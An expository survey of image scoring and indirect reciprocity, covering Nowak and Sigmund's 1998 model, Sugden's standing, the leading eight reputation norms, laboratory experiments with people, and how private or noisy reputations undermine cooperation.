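# Image scoring and indirect reciprocity, from Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 model to AI agents

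## The 1998 image-scoring model

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation in which a third party returns the help. For example, Anna helps Ben, Carla hears of it, and Carla later helps Anna, although Anna has never helped her. Image scoring is the simplest formal account of how such help could persist. Each person has an image score, which rises by one when they help someone and falls by one when they refuse. Others look at this score before deciding whether to help that person. The biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund introduced the idea in 1998 in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* and a companion paper, *The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*.

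The model addresses an old puzzle about why individuals give something up to help others when natural selection favours whoever leaves more offspring. Kin selection explains help between relatives, who share genes. Direct reciprocity explains help between people who meet repeatedly, since the recipient can repay the favour later. Neither explains help to a stranger whom the helper will never see again. Such encounters are common, and in a later review, *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (2005) argue that they are becoming more so, as one-off deals between anonymous partners replace long dealings between neighbours. Their example is online auctions. On eBay, each party to a sale could raise or lower the other's public rating by a point, which made the rating very nearly an image score.

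The term "indirect reciprocity" comes from the biologist Richard Alexander. In *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), he defines it as helping someone and expecting the return from a third party, whereas in direct reciprocity the helper expects it from the person helped. He described two patterns of indirect reciprocity. In the first, help travels round a loop, with A helping B, B helping C and C helping A. In the second, C sees A help B and later helps A because of it. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled the loops in 1989 and found that they sustain cooperation only when they are small, closed and long-lasting. The second pattern requires only reputation, not a loop. Alexander thought that human moral systems grew out of this pattern, and it is the one Nowak and Sigmund set out to model.

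### The game and its terms

Each encounter is a donation game. One player, the donor, can give another, the recipient, a benefit b at a cost c to itself, with b larger than c. If the donor refuses, neither player gains or loses anything. In a single game, the donor always does better by refusing. Yet a population in which everybody helps earns b − c per encounter, compared with zero if nobody helps.

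Players in these models follow fixed strategies and don't need to reason about any of this. A strategy that earns more leaves more copies of itself in the next generation, through inheritance or imitation. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, it earns more than any rare alternative, so that none can spread. Ties matter a good deal here, and a strategy that only ties with a rare alternative does not meet this definition. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) requires the rare strategy to earn strictly less than the common one.

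The 1998 simulations leave out two kinds of mistake that recur in this literature. An execution error occurs when a donor who meant to help fails to, perhaps for lack of means. An assessment error occurs when an observer records the wrong reputation. Players may lack information in some versions of the simulations, but they never misread an act they have seen.

### One hundred players

Each generation of the basic simulation starts with 100 players whose score s is zero, on the assumption that children do not inherit their parents' image. The program draws 125 pairs at random, one after another, and makes one member of each pair the donor. Every player has a threshold k, and the donor helps if the recipient's score is at least k. Helping costs the donor 0.1, gives the recipient 1 and adds a point to the donor's score. Refusing costs nothing and takes a point away. The recipient's score does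 not change. After the last pairing the players leave offspring in proportion to what they have earned, and the offspring inherit the threshold. (The program adds 0.1 per interaction to keep payoffs from going negative.)

Scores run from −5 to 5 and thresholds (k) from −5 to 6. A player with k = −5 is an unconditional cooperator, because every score meets that threshold, and a player with k = 6 is an unconditional defector. Players with thresholds in between discriminate to varying degrees. The important boundary is between k = 0 and k = 1, because newcomers start with a score of zero. Players with k of 0 or less will help a newcomer, while those with k of 1 or more help only players who have already raised their score by helping others. In a population made up entirely of players with k of 1 or more, nobody ever helps.

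With 125 pairings, each player takes part in 2.5 interactions on average. The chances of meeting the same partner again, or of a chain of favours leading back to the player who started it, are negligible, so direct reciprocity cannot explain the cooperation.

Nowak and Sigmund started their main run from a random mix of thresholds. After 10 generations, the thresholds −1, 0, 2 and 5 had become more common. Defection therefore persisted, since a player with k = 5 in practice never helps. After 20 generations, −4, −1 and 0 dominated. By generation 150 almost everyone had k = 0, and the last other threshold disappeared at generation 166. The threshold k = 0 is the strictest of the cooperative ones. A player who uses it helps newcomers but refuses anyone who has refused more often than they have helped.

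That result comes from a single run in which a donor loses a tenth of what the recipient gains. The more general finding is weaker. Without mutation, the population always ends with one threshold, either cooperative or uncooperative, and cooperation wins more often when there are more pairings per generation. With mutation, about two interactions per lifetime were enough for cooperation. That is surprisingly few, because a defector with two interactions suffers for refusing only if they are the donor in the first and the recipient in the second, which happens one time in four.

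### Why the cooperation does not last

Nowak and Sigmund also ran the model with mutation. Each offspring had a probability of 0.001 of taking a random threshold instead of its parent's, which in a population of 100 means about one mutant every ten generations. They raised the number of pairings to 300 and followed the population for ten million generations, but it never settled. Discriminators with k = 0 or −1 displaced the defectors and persisted for long periods. Then players with k = −4 or −5, who help practically anyone, became common. Defectors exploited them and took over, until strict discriminators came back and the cycle started again. When Nowak and Sigmund removed the unconditional cooperators from the simulation, cooperative populations lasted much longer.

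Selection does not stop unconditional cooperators from spreading among discriminators, because the two earn the same when everyone helps. Everyone then has a good score, so discriminators never refuse anyone and behave exactly as unconditional cooperators do. The two strategies' shares of the population change at random, which biologists call drift, and eventually too few discriminators remain to deter defectors. Discriminators beat defectors but only tie with unconditional cooperators, so by the strict definition above they are not evolutionarily stable against every alternative.

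The companion paper works this out for a reduced model with two scores, good and bad, and exactly two rounds, in each of which every player acts once as donor and once as recipient. With b = 1 and c = 0.1, a few defectors who invade a population of discriminators and unconditional cooperators fail at once if discriminators make up more than 20% of the population, and take over if discriminators make up less than about 11%. Between these thresholds, the defectors first multiply at the expense of the unconditional cooperators, but discriminators then gain on them and the defectors die out, leaving more discriminators than before. A population that defectors invade often may therefore be safer than one they invade rarely, since long periods without an invasion give drift time to carry the share of discriminators below the lower threshold. But when the number of rounds is random instead of fixed,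 the two thresholds in the companion paper's equations merge into one and the intermediate range disappears.

The tie between discriminators and unconditional cooperators holds only if donors never fail to help by mistake. If they sometimes do, some players always have bad scores, and discriminators refuse to help them while unconditional cooperators still do. Nowak and Sigmund report in their 2005 review that selection then replaces drift and holds the two strategies at a definite mixture. Whether defectors can invade this mixture depends on further assumptions, including how the number of rounds varies.

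### On-lookers

The version described so far assumes that everyone knows everyone's score, which is plausible at best in a very small community. In another version of the simulation, only the recipient and about ten randomly chosen onlookers learn what a donor did. Each player keeps a private record of everyone else's score, so the same person can have a score of 2 in one player's record and −1 in another's. Researchers later modeled this kind of disagreement between observers. A player with no information about a recipient assigns them a score of zero.

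As the group grew, the number of on-lookers stayed at ten and the total number of pairings stayed at ten times the group size, so pairings per head did not change. Players with cooperative thresholds (k of 0 or less) made up 90% of the population on average in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Cooperation fell because ten on-lookers are half of a group of 20 but only a tenth of a group of 100, so a defector in the larger group keeps meeting donors who have not seen its past behavior. According to Nowak and Sigmund, more interactions per head can make up for this by giving players more chances to learn about each other.

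### How much knowledge is enough

The two-score model gives an exact condition for how much players must know about each other. A player's score is good if they helped on their last turn as donor and bad if they refused, and newcomers count as good. There are two strategies. Defectors never help, and discriminators help only recipients with a good score. A discriminator knows the recipient's score with probability q and otherwise assumes that it is good. Nowak and Sigmund also let this optimism vary and found that, wherever indirect reciprocity works at all, more trusting discriminators displace less trusting ones. In each round, every player is equally likely to be donor or recipient. Another round follows with probability w, so the mean number of rounds is 1/(1 − w).

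Suppose that nearly everyone is a discriminator and one defector appears. The discriminators have good scores and always help each other. Each pays c half the time and receives b half the time, so a discriminator earns (b − c)/2 per round. The defector pays nothing. Their score stays good until their first turn as donor, so in round n it is still good with probability (1/2)^(n−1). After that only donors who do not know the score will help, a fraction 1 − q of them. The defector's expected payoff in round n is therefore

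(b/2) × [1 − q + q(1/2)^(n−1)].

Adding up the rounds, each weighted by the chance that the game gets that far, gives a lifetime total of (b − c)/(2(1 − w)) for a discriminator and (b/2) × [(1 − q)/(1 − w) + 2q/(2 − w)] for the defector. The discriminator comes out ahead if

(bq − c)/(1 − w) > 2bq/(2 − w).

Both sides have a plain meaning, apart from a common factor of two. On the left is the discriminator's lifetime advantage over a defector with a bad score from the start. On the right is the head start that a real defector enjoys while the score is still good. The head start is positive, so the left side must be positive as well, and this requires

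q > c/b.

The chance of knowing a recipient's score must exceed the ratio of cost to benefit. If it does, solving the inequality for the number of rounds gives the other condition:

1/(1 − w) > (bq + c)/(bq − c).

The game must last enough rounds for the defector's bad reputation to outweigh the early advantage. With the values of the main simulation, b = 1, c = 0.1 and q = 1, the right side is 1.1/0.9, so about 1.2 rounds are enough. If c is 0.4 and players know only half the scores, the right side is 0.9/0.1, so the population needs more than 9 rounds on average. With the same c, if players know only 40% of the scores, no number of rounds is enough.

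Under these conditions, an established population of discriminators can keep defectors out. To become established, discriminators must already make up more than c(2 − w)/(bwq) of the population. With c/b = 0.1, full knowledge (q = 1) and two rounds on average (w = 0.5), the threshold is 30%. A few discriminators among defectors would die out, so discriminators must either start above the threshold or reach it through a chance fluctuation.

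Nowak and Sigmund pointed out that q > c/b resembles Hamilton's rule, the central result of kin selection. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative if r > c/b, where r is the coefficient of relatedness, the chance that the relative carries the same gene (one half for full siblings, one eighth for cousins). Both rules discount the benefit by a probability, which for kin is the chance that the benefit reaches a copy of the gene and for strangers is the chance that the next donor knows what the player did last time. With c/b = 0.4, selection favours helping a brother but not a cousin, and it can favour helping a stranger where people know half of each other's scores. Hamilton's rule has no counterpart to the condition on rounds, however, because a gene in a brother benefits at once, while a reputation helps only if there is a later occasion to use it. In *Learning to cooperate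 in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) find that discrimination under image scoring is stable for learning agents if and only if γq > c/b, where γ is the weight that an agent gives to future rewards.

### The price of refusing

The image score records whether a donor helped, but not the reputation of the person who was helped or refused. A discriminator who refuses to help a notorious defector therefore loses a point, just as the defector would for refusing, and may not receive help the next time. Nowak and Sigmund recognized this problem from the start. Robert Sugden's older notion of standing avoids it, because refusing to help someone with a bad reputation does not damage one's own. Nowak and Sigmund thought standing was closer to how communities really work, but that it demanded more of the players and was more vulnerable to errors of perception.

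Nowak and Sigmund also simulated players who looked only at their own score, helping when it was low and refusing when it was high, which would seem to be the better strategy for a purely self-interested donor. Fewer than 0.1% of encounters ended in help. Strategies that took both scores into account produced far more help. When donors helped only if the recipient's score was high enough and their own was still low, between 55% and 57% of encounters ended in help. When either condition was enough, the figure was 70% to 80%, although unconditional defectors were then the most common single type. Cooperation therefore depends on some players refusing to help low scorers, even though refusing puts them at a disadvantage.

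The stability conditions above don't account for the fact that discriminators lower their own scores when they refuse to help low scorers. In a population of discriminators who never make mistakes, this hardly matters, because everyone's score is good and there is hardly anyone to refuse. Once execution errors occur, there are always low scorers to refuse. Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd therefore concluded in *A tale of two defectors* (2003) that indirect reciprocity cannot rest on image scoring when such errors occur.

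## Standing, the leading eight, and how people judge a refusal to help

Even when reputations are public, so that all observers share one opinion of each player, image scoring gives discriminators no reason to discriminate. The biologists Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein made this objection in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (2001).

They argue that helping improves a donor's own score, which later donors will look at, by the same amount and at the same cost c whoever the recipient is. The donor's gain from helping therefore doesn't depend on the recipient's score. A self-interested donor should ignore that score and look at their own, helping when another point is worth more than c and refusing when their score is already high enough. Selection should favour such donors over discriminators. But once these donors are common, hardly anyone refuses to help a recipient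 because of a low score, so a high score no longer attracts help and nobody has a reason to help in order to earn one.

Players who looked only at their own score produced almost no help in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations. Leimar and Hammerstein simulated a population divided into groups, and image scoring lost to a rule called standing. They allowed that image scoring can sustain help if the cost of helping is very small or drift is strong. Drift is strongest in a small isolated group, where it can keep a strategy common even though selection works against that strategy. Gene flow joins groups into one large population, where selection has more effect.

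### Standing

The economist Robert Sugden had already described a rule without this fault in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986). Everyone starts in good standing. A player loses it by refusing to help someone in good standing, but not by refusing someone who has lost theirs. The standing strategy is to help recipients in good standing and refuse the others.

Suppose that Ben refuses to help Carla, who has done nothing wrong. Anna then refuses to help Ben, and later Carla must decide whether to help Anna. Under image scoring, Anna and Ben both have a score of −1, so Carla refuses Anna, and Carla's own score drops to −1 too. Under standing, only Ben has lost good standing, so Carla helps Anna. If Anna had helped Ben, she would have given up c and her standing would be no better. The recipient's reputation therefore affects the donor's own interest, because Anna would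 lose future help by refusing Carla but not by refusing Ben.

Execution errors widen the gap between the two rules. Take the version with two scores, good and bad, in which every player is a discriminator and acts as donor once per round, and let intended help fail with probability e. Under image scoring, a donor comes out good only if the recipient is good and the help succeeds. If g is the share of good players in one round, the share in the next round is

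(1 − e)g.

This shrinks every round and never recovers. With e = 0.01, half the players have a bad score after 69 rounds, and in the end nobody helps anybody. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, accordingly describe a bad image under this norm as contagious. Under standing, a donor who refuses a bad recipient comes out good as well, so the next share is

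(1 − e)g + (1 − g) = 1 − eg,

which settles at g = 1/(1 + e), or about 99% for the same error rate.

Panchanathan and Boyd rejected image scoring because of such errors, but they found in the same 2003 paper that a standing strategy is evolutionarily stable despite them. Tracking standing requires more information than keeping an image score, because an observer has to know why a donor acted as well as what the donor did.

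### Eight norms out of 4,096

Standing is one of many possible social norms, or rules for what should count as good. A norm is first-order if the verdict depends only on the donor's action, as in image scoring. A second-order norm also uses the recipient's reputation, and a third-order norm adds the reputation the donor had before acting.

With two actions and two reputations, a third-order norm assigns a verdict to each of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible norms. A strategy specifies a decision for each of the four combinations of the donor's and the recipient's reputation, which gives 2⁴ = 16 strategies. In *How should we define goodness?* (2004), Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa tested all 256 × 16 = 4,096 pairs, with small rates of execution and assessment error. They kept the pairs in which cooperation stayed high and no other strategy could invade. Eight pairs passed.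 These are the leading eight, and image scoring is not among them. Glynatsi and colleagues have since derived analytically which norms are evolutionarily stable when reputations are public, and found the same eight.

Lee, Murase and Baek (2021), in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, list the eight in full. They agree on five verdicts and differ on the remaining three:

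| What the donor did | New reputation of a good donor | New reputation of a bad donor |
|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | Good | Good |
| Refused a good recipient | Bad | Bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | Good (justified refusal) | Free |
| Helped a bad recipient | Free | Free |

Each of the three free entries can be good or bad, which gives eight norms. Under all of them, donors help good recipients, and good donors refuse bad ones. The strategies differ only when a bad donor meets a bad recipient. The donor refuses under six of the norms but helps under the other two, because there helping would restore their reputation and refusing would not.

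The five fixed entries are enough to answer Leimar and Hammerstein's objection. A good donor who refuses a good recipient saves c but loses the larger benefit b at the next chance to receive help. A good donor who refuses a bad recipient keeps a good reputation, so helping would waste c. In both cases the donor does best by discriminating, provided that further encounters are likely enough. The entries also let a player who has refused by mistake regain a good reputation by helping a good recipient once.

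Simple Standing is the most lenient of the eight. All three free entries are good, so a donor gets a bad reputation only for refusing a good recipient. Under Stern Judging, a donor becomes bad by helping a bad recipient and good by refusing one, whatever the donor's earlier reputation. Sasaki and colleagues point out that these two are the only second-order norms of the eight. For the other six, observers must also remember their earlier opinion of the donor.

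Ohtsuki and Iwasa's search gives no basis for choosing between the eight, because it compares strategies under a single shared norm and doesn't make norms compete. Jorge Pacheco, Francisco Santos and Fabio Chalub made norms compete in *Stern-judging* (2006). They divided a population into tribes, each with its own norm. Within a tribe, members came to adopt the strategies that earned the highest payoffs under its norm. The tribes also competed, and those whose members earned more tended to pass on their norms. This competition favoured Stern Judging.

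Stern Judging may work well for two reasons. First, a donor always has exactly one choice that earns a good reputation, so even a bad donor can recover at once. Second, unconditional cooperators lose their good reputation as soon as they help someone bad. Among image scorers, these cooperators can spread by drift and allow defectors to invade. But the norm is harsh, since it treats helping a bad person as an offence. It also depends on public reputations and fails badly when observers disagree about who is bad.

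### Image scoring in the laboratory

People may use image scoring even if it is unstable in theory. In *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, Wedekind and Milinski (2000) tested this with 79 Swiss students in eight groups. The students played six rounds under pseudonyms, and in each round everyone was once a donor and once a recipient. Giving cost the donor 2 francs and brought the recipient 4. The students knew that direct reciprocity was impossible, and donors saw all of the recipient's earlier choices before deciding. In seven of the eight groups, the recipients who got money had higher image scores on average than those who got nothing.

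*Cooperation through Image Scoring* (2020) describes a close replication with 60 participants in London. Recipients who got money had scores 0.92 points above the average for their group and round, and recipients who got nothing were 0.46 points below it. Many individual decisions went against this pattern, and a second analysis was significant only when it excluded players who always gave or never gave. The replication did not confirm another original finding, that stingy players are choosier about whom they help. Players who gave more finished with less money, perhaps because twelve rounds are too few to recover the money through a better reputation, though some players also had more turns as donor by chance.

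None of this separates image scoring from standing, because donors favour generous recipients under either rule. The rules differ in how they judge a person who refused to help somebody with a bad reputation, and such cases are rare unless an experimenter creates them. Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, created them by planting a player in each of 23 groups of seven who had secret instructions to refuse every time. The other six soon had grounds to refuse the planted player. Doing so should not have hurt their reputations if the group judged by standing, but should have if it judged by image scoring.

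Participants penalised people for refusing to help the planted player almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. People who had refused the planted player also became more generous to the rest of the group, which makes more sense if they expected the refusal to hurt their reputation than if they expected others to see it as justified. In 12 of the groups, the experimenters also displayed information about the recipient's past recipients, with no obvious effect. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, suggests that the display added little because everyone had already watched all the earlier decisions.

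### The burden on memory

Milinski and colleagues suspected that standing demands too much working memory. To know whether Anna's refusal to help Ben was justified, Carla must know Ben's standing at that moment. If Ben had refused someone too, she must know whether that refusal was justified, and so on back to a decision that settles the matter. Missing one of these decisions is enough to leave her unable to judge Anna's refusal. Image scores are much less sensitive to missing information. Milinski notes that if a recipient's score is +15, it makes no difference that an observer missed a few of their decisions.

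This is a plausible explanation, and it limits what we can conclude about the leading eight from the 2001 result. Ohtsuki and Iwasa assume that each person has already been labeled good or bad, so a donor only has to read the label. Milinski's participants had to work out the labels themselves, for six other people over 16 rounds. They may have used image scoring because they thought it was fair, or because they couldn't keep track of anything more complex.

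If memory is the obstacle, people should use a recipient's past more when they can see it at a glance. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005) presented it that way in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*. Their 192 students played 14 rounds and never met the same partner twice. A gift was worth $1.25 to the recipient and cost the donor either $0.25 or $0.75. Some donors knew nothing about the recipient, and some knew whether the recipient had given or refused in their last turn as donor. Others also knew the previous choice of the person the recipient had given to or refused, which is just enough to tell whether a recipient who refused had turned down a giver or someone who had also refused.

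At the high cost, second-order information clearly increased giving. Both sessions with it had more giving than both sessions with first-order information, which in turn had more than the sessions with none. At the low cost, second-order information again went with the most giving, but the other sessions came in mixed order and the evidence is weaker. Over the whole experiment, donors gave to 71% of recipients who had given last time and to 37% of those who had not. Reputation was not the only influence. Donors who had just received a gift gave 71% of the time, against 33% for the others, and there was a fair amount of giving even where donors had no information.

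### Do people ask why?

An increase in giving when donors have second-order information does not prove that they reward justified refusals. Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation-based cooperation*, examined how donors used this information. Their 160 participants played 100 rounds in groups of ten, and a donor had to give up 200 points for the recipient to receive 250. Donors saw the recipient's last three decisions. In most groups, they could also click on one of these decisions to see what the recipient had known when making it. Clicking was free in six groups and cost 5 points in another six, while four control groups did not have the option.

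Donors often clicked for more information, mainly about refusals, which accounted for 62.5% of requests when the information was free and 87.5% when it cost something. They clicked most when the recipient's record was mixed, as one would expect when the score alone doesn't settle whether to help. Donors were much more willing to help a recipient who had refused an unhelpful person than one who had refused a helpful person. They therefore treated some refusals as justified, contrary to the 2001 result. The information made less difference to cooperation than the theory might suggest. Donors helped 60% of the time when it was free, 51% when it was costly and 48% when it was unavailable, and the differences were not statistically significant.

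Swakman and colleagues also classified the participants individually. The largest group looked only at how often the recipient had helped. They helped 4% of recipients who had refused three times and 81% of those who had given three times. A substantial minority also used second-order information, and all but one of them responded to the reasons behind refusals, as standing requires. Only one person responded to whom the recipient had helped, the distinguishing feature of Stern Judging. A few participants, whom Swakman and colleagues call cautious defectors, behaved like Leimar and Hammerstein's self-interested donor. They watched their own record and helped 60% of the time when it was poor, but only 15% after they had given twice in a row. Their small number helps explain why image scoring works better among people than in Leimar and Hammerstein's simulations.

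In all these experiments, researchers had to infer the norm from what donors did with their money. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, instead asked people directly for their judgments, in three experiments in Japan with 200 people each. In one, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over a night shift, and the colleague agrees or declines. The worker is either popular and always willing to cover for others, or a shirker. Participants rated the colleague on a scale from 3 to 15.

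Participants approved of helping the popular worker and disapproved of refusing. They also approved of helping the shirker, with a median rating of 12, which is hard to reconcile with Stern Judging. The median for refusing the shirker was 9, the exact midpoint of the scale, as it was in the other two experiments, one about personal advice and one about a donation game. The ratings had one peak, in the centre, whereas a split between image scorers who disapprove and followers of Simple Standing who approve would have produced two.

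The neutral ratings from 2020 may be compatible with the leading eight, which all require that a good donor stay good after a justified refusal. Participants knew nothing about the colleague's earlier reputation, so a neutral rating may mean that the refusal left it unchanged. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, tested this with 1,850 responses to 18 versions of the story, in which the donor too could have a good, bad or unknown reputation. Helping always raised the donor's reputation by a step, unless it was already at the top, and refusing usually lowered it by a step. But refusing a bad recipient left it unchanged, so a good donor stayed good, as the leading eight require, and a bad donor stayed bad.

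With only two reputations, this is one of the leading eight. In terms of the table, helping a bad recipient makes any donor good, and refusing one leaves a bad donor bad. It is a third-order norm, so it is formally more complex than Simple Standing or Stern Judging, but observers may find it easier to apply because they don't have to update a donor's reputation when the donor refuses a bad recipient. The evidence is limited because nearly all the participants were Japanese adults, and they were rating how reliable and likeable a fictional colleague was, with none of their own money at stake.

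Leaving reputations alone in such cases may also help cooperation get started. Sasaki and colleagues analysed a norm called Staying, under which observers ignore everything a donor does to a bad recipient. They calculated what share of discriminators is needed to displace a population of defectors. When the cost of helping is a quarter of the benefit and each kind of error occurs 1% of the time, their formulas give about 26% under image scoring, Simple Standing and Stern Judging, and about 0.3% under Staying. When most people are defectors, most refusals are directed at defectors. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, defectors earn good reputations for refusing each other, so discriminators help them. Under image scoring, discriminators damage their own scores by refusing defectors. Staying avoids both problems because refusing a bad recipient doesn't change the donor's reputation.

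The three-valued norm from the 2025 experiment is less secure. Yamamoto and colleagues simulated it with a benefit of three times the cost. With 2% execution errors and 2% mutation, players who helped good and neutral recipients eventually took over, and nearly every encounter ended in help. With 5% errors and 1% mutation, the population got stuck with players who helped only neutral recipients and refused even good ones, and about a third of encounters ended in help.

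## Reputations when observers err or disagree, and language models as judges

The case for the leading eight assumes public reputations. Observers share one record of each player, so if they make a mistake, they all make the same one. With private reputations, as in the 1998 simulations with onlookers, each observer keeps their own record, and one person's error can start a series of disagreements.

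### How one mistake spreads

Suppose everyone follows Stern Judging, and Anna refuses to help Carla because she wrongly believes Carla is bad. Anna considers her refusal justified, but Ben knows Carla is good, so he now thinks Anna is bad. Eve didn't see the refusal, still thinks well of Anna, and helps her. Ben now thinks Eve is bad too, because she helped someone he considers bad, while others who missed the refusal think Eve is good. Anna's one mistake about Carla has led the group to disagree about Carla, Anna and Eve, although everyone applied the same norm correctly from then on.

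Under image scoring, Ben and everyone else who saw Anna refuse would lower her score, whatever they thought of Carla. Eve's score would rise in the same way. Observers can still disagree because they saw different acts or misread one, but a wrong opinion of Carla doesn't affect how they judge the people who deal with her. Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024), in *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity*, therefore use the same equations for image scoring whether reputations are public or private.

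A short calculation shows how far the disagreement goes under Stern Judging. Take two observers who watch every encounter, in a population where everyone acts as donor once per round. If they agree about the recipient, they reach the same verdict on the donor. If they disagree about the recipient, they reach opposite verdicts. Now let each observer record the wrong verdict with probability e. If they agree about a share A of the players in one round, their agreement A′ in the next round satisfies

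A′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)² × (A − 1/2).

With e = 0.01, the excess over one half in the probability that the observers agree shrinks by about 4% per round and halves every 17 rounds. Eventually they agree no more often than they would by chance, and a lower error rate only delays this.

### The leading eight under private reputations

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested all eight norms under these conditions. In the main simulations, players missed one encounter in ten and misjudged one in twenty of those they saw. Laura Schmid's doctoral thesis, *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (2021), includes the study with detailed results.

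One simulation had 90 players, with equal numbers of unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and followers of one of the eight norms. After two million encounters, followers of Stern Judging had essentially random opinions of everyone, including defectors. Followers of Judging, the strictest of the eight, thought everyone was bad. Followers of the other six norms could still tell defectors from the rest.

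Being able to identify defectors was often not enough to sustain cooperation. Hilbe and colleagues next let 50 players imitate whoever earned more, with help worth five times as much to the recipient as it cost the donor. Defectors predominated against four of the norms, including Simple Standing and Stern Judging. Players using Judging coexisted with defectors, but nobody cooperated. Two other norms had moderate success, and only Consistent Standing became the population's usual norm. Under Consistent Standing, a good donor becomes bad by helping a bad recipient, but a bad donor can become good again by helping anyone. Even with the three more successful norms, cooperation typically stayed below 70%.

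These results assume that new strategies appear very rarely, so the population nearly always has a single strategy. When mutations were more frequent, the same three norms could coexist with unconditional cooperators and sustain cooperation much of the time. Cooperation is therefore possible with private reputations, but the leading eight lose most of the advantage they have when everyone agrees.

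### Why Simple Standing can survive and Stern Judging cannot

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki explain much of this pattern in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023). They calculated how many observers consider each player good, and whether a rare unconditional cooperator or defector would earn more than the rest. The eight norms fall into three groups, depending on how observers judge help given to a bad recipient.

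| Verdict on helping a bad recipient | Norms | Encounters that end in help | Resistance to invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, if the donor was good | Simple Standing and three others | About 97% | Stable if b/c is between 1 and 2 |
| Bad if the donor was good, good if the donor was bad | Consistent Standing and one other | About 80% | Stable over a wider range |
| Bad in both cases | Stern Judging and Judging | At most 50% | Defectors always invade Stern Judging, and invade Judging unless b/c is very high |

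The first two cooperation figures apply when assessment errors are rare and 3% of actions go wrong. The range from 1 to 2 applies when assessment errors are rare and donors make no execution errors.

Under Simple Standing, the disagreement about Anna does not extend to Eve. Ben thinks Eve helped a bad person and others think she helped a good one, but they all judge her good. Observers can still disagree about refusals, but most encounters end in help, so errors rarely spread. Defectors fail because nearly everyone sees them refuse to help people in good standing.

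The weakness of Simple Standing is its leniency towards unconditional cooperators. Let e again be a small rate of assessment error, with no execution errors. A follower of Simple Standing wrongly thinks that a share e of the others are bad and refuses to help them, and nearly everyone else considers these refusals unjustified. Any given observer therefore thinks badly of this player about 2e of the time, half of it because of such refusals and half because of the observer's own errors. An unconditional cooperator never refuses, so observers think badly of them only e of the time. The cooperator receives help more often, which is worth be, but also gives help in the 2e of encounters where the other player would refuse, which costs 2ce. The cooperator comes out ahead if

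b > 2c.

This gives the upper limit in the table. It also explains why Simple Standing lost to defectors when the benefit was five times the cost. At that ratio unconditional cooperators can spread, and defectors can then exploit them. Consistent Standing resists better because a good donor who helps a bad recipient loses their good reputation, so unconditional cooperators sometimes go without help.

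Stern Judging has a more basic problem. Once opinions are random, half the observers think well of any player, whatever the player does. When a defector refuses to help someone, the observers who dislike the recipient approve. Defectors therefore receive help as often as discriminators do, about half the time, but never give any. If each player acts equally often as donor and recipient, a discriminator earns (b − c)/2 for each pair of turns and a defector earns b/2. Raising the benefit doesn't remove the defector's advantage, because both receive the benefit equally often.

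"Stable" in the table means only that unconditional cooperators and defectors cannot invade, though other strategies may be able to. Schmid describes one that can invade Consistent Standing when the benefit is between 1.5 and 5 times the cost. This strategy differs from Consistent Standing only in judging a good donor who refuses a bad recipient as bad.

### Restoring agreement

Schmid reports that a little generosity doesn't solve this problem for the leading eight, although in direct reciprocity, occasionally forgiving a partner's refusal can restore cooperation after a mistake. If observers sometimes assign a good reputation where the norm requires a bad one, each does so independently, which creates new disagreements. Donors who sometimes help recipients with bad reputations do less harm, but they raise cooperation only slightly, if at all.

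In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) replaced the labels good and bad with a numerical score, much like the one in the 1998 model. Observers still apply one of the leading eight norms, but they add a point for a good verdict and subtract one for a bad verdict, and a person counts as good if their score reaches a threshold. If Anna misreads one of Carla's acts, Carla's score falls by a point but usually still reaches the threshold. Anna therefore helps Carla, and Ben doesn't lower Anna's score for refusing. With these scores, four of the eight norms became more likely to evolve and kept cooperation high even when errors were fairly common.

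Another remedy is for people to exchange opinions. In *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018), a press account of the 2018 study, Hilbe's team report early numerical evidence that communication reduces errors and increases cooperation. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) model gossip as a series of steps in which one randomly chosen person adopts another's opinions. After an average of t steps per person, a fraction e^(−t) of the original disagreements remains, or 37% after one step each and 5% after three. In this model gossip makes people agree without making them more accurate, since a disagreement is as likely to end in a shared bad opinion as in a shared good one.

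A public record removes disagreement between observers, because everyone adopts the same verdict at once. But people have to trust whoever keeps the record, just as they have to trust those who gossip.

Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, found a remedy that needs no communication, which they call "look twice, forgive once". Each observer looks at two of a person's acts, chosen at random, and considers the person good if at least one of those acts was good.

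Its effect on Stern Judging is easy to follow in a population of discriminators without errors. Let r be the chance that one player thinks well of another. An observer approves of an act if donor and observer both think the recipient good, or both think the recipient bad, which has probability

p = r² + (1 − r)².

If opinions start random, r = 0.5 and p = 0.5. When observers judge by a single act, r stays at 0.5. When they look at two acts and need only one to seem good, the chance of a good opinion is 1 − (1 − p)² = 0.75, which becomes the new r. Repeating the calculation gives 0.86, 0.94 and 0.99, so the players come to think well of each other and therefore agree. Requiring both acts to seem good makes reputations worse, because each extra look is another chance to see something bad.

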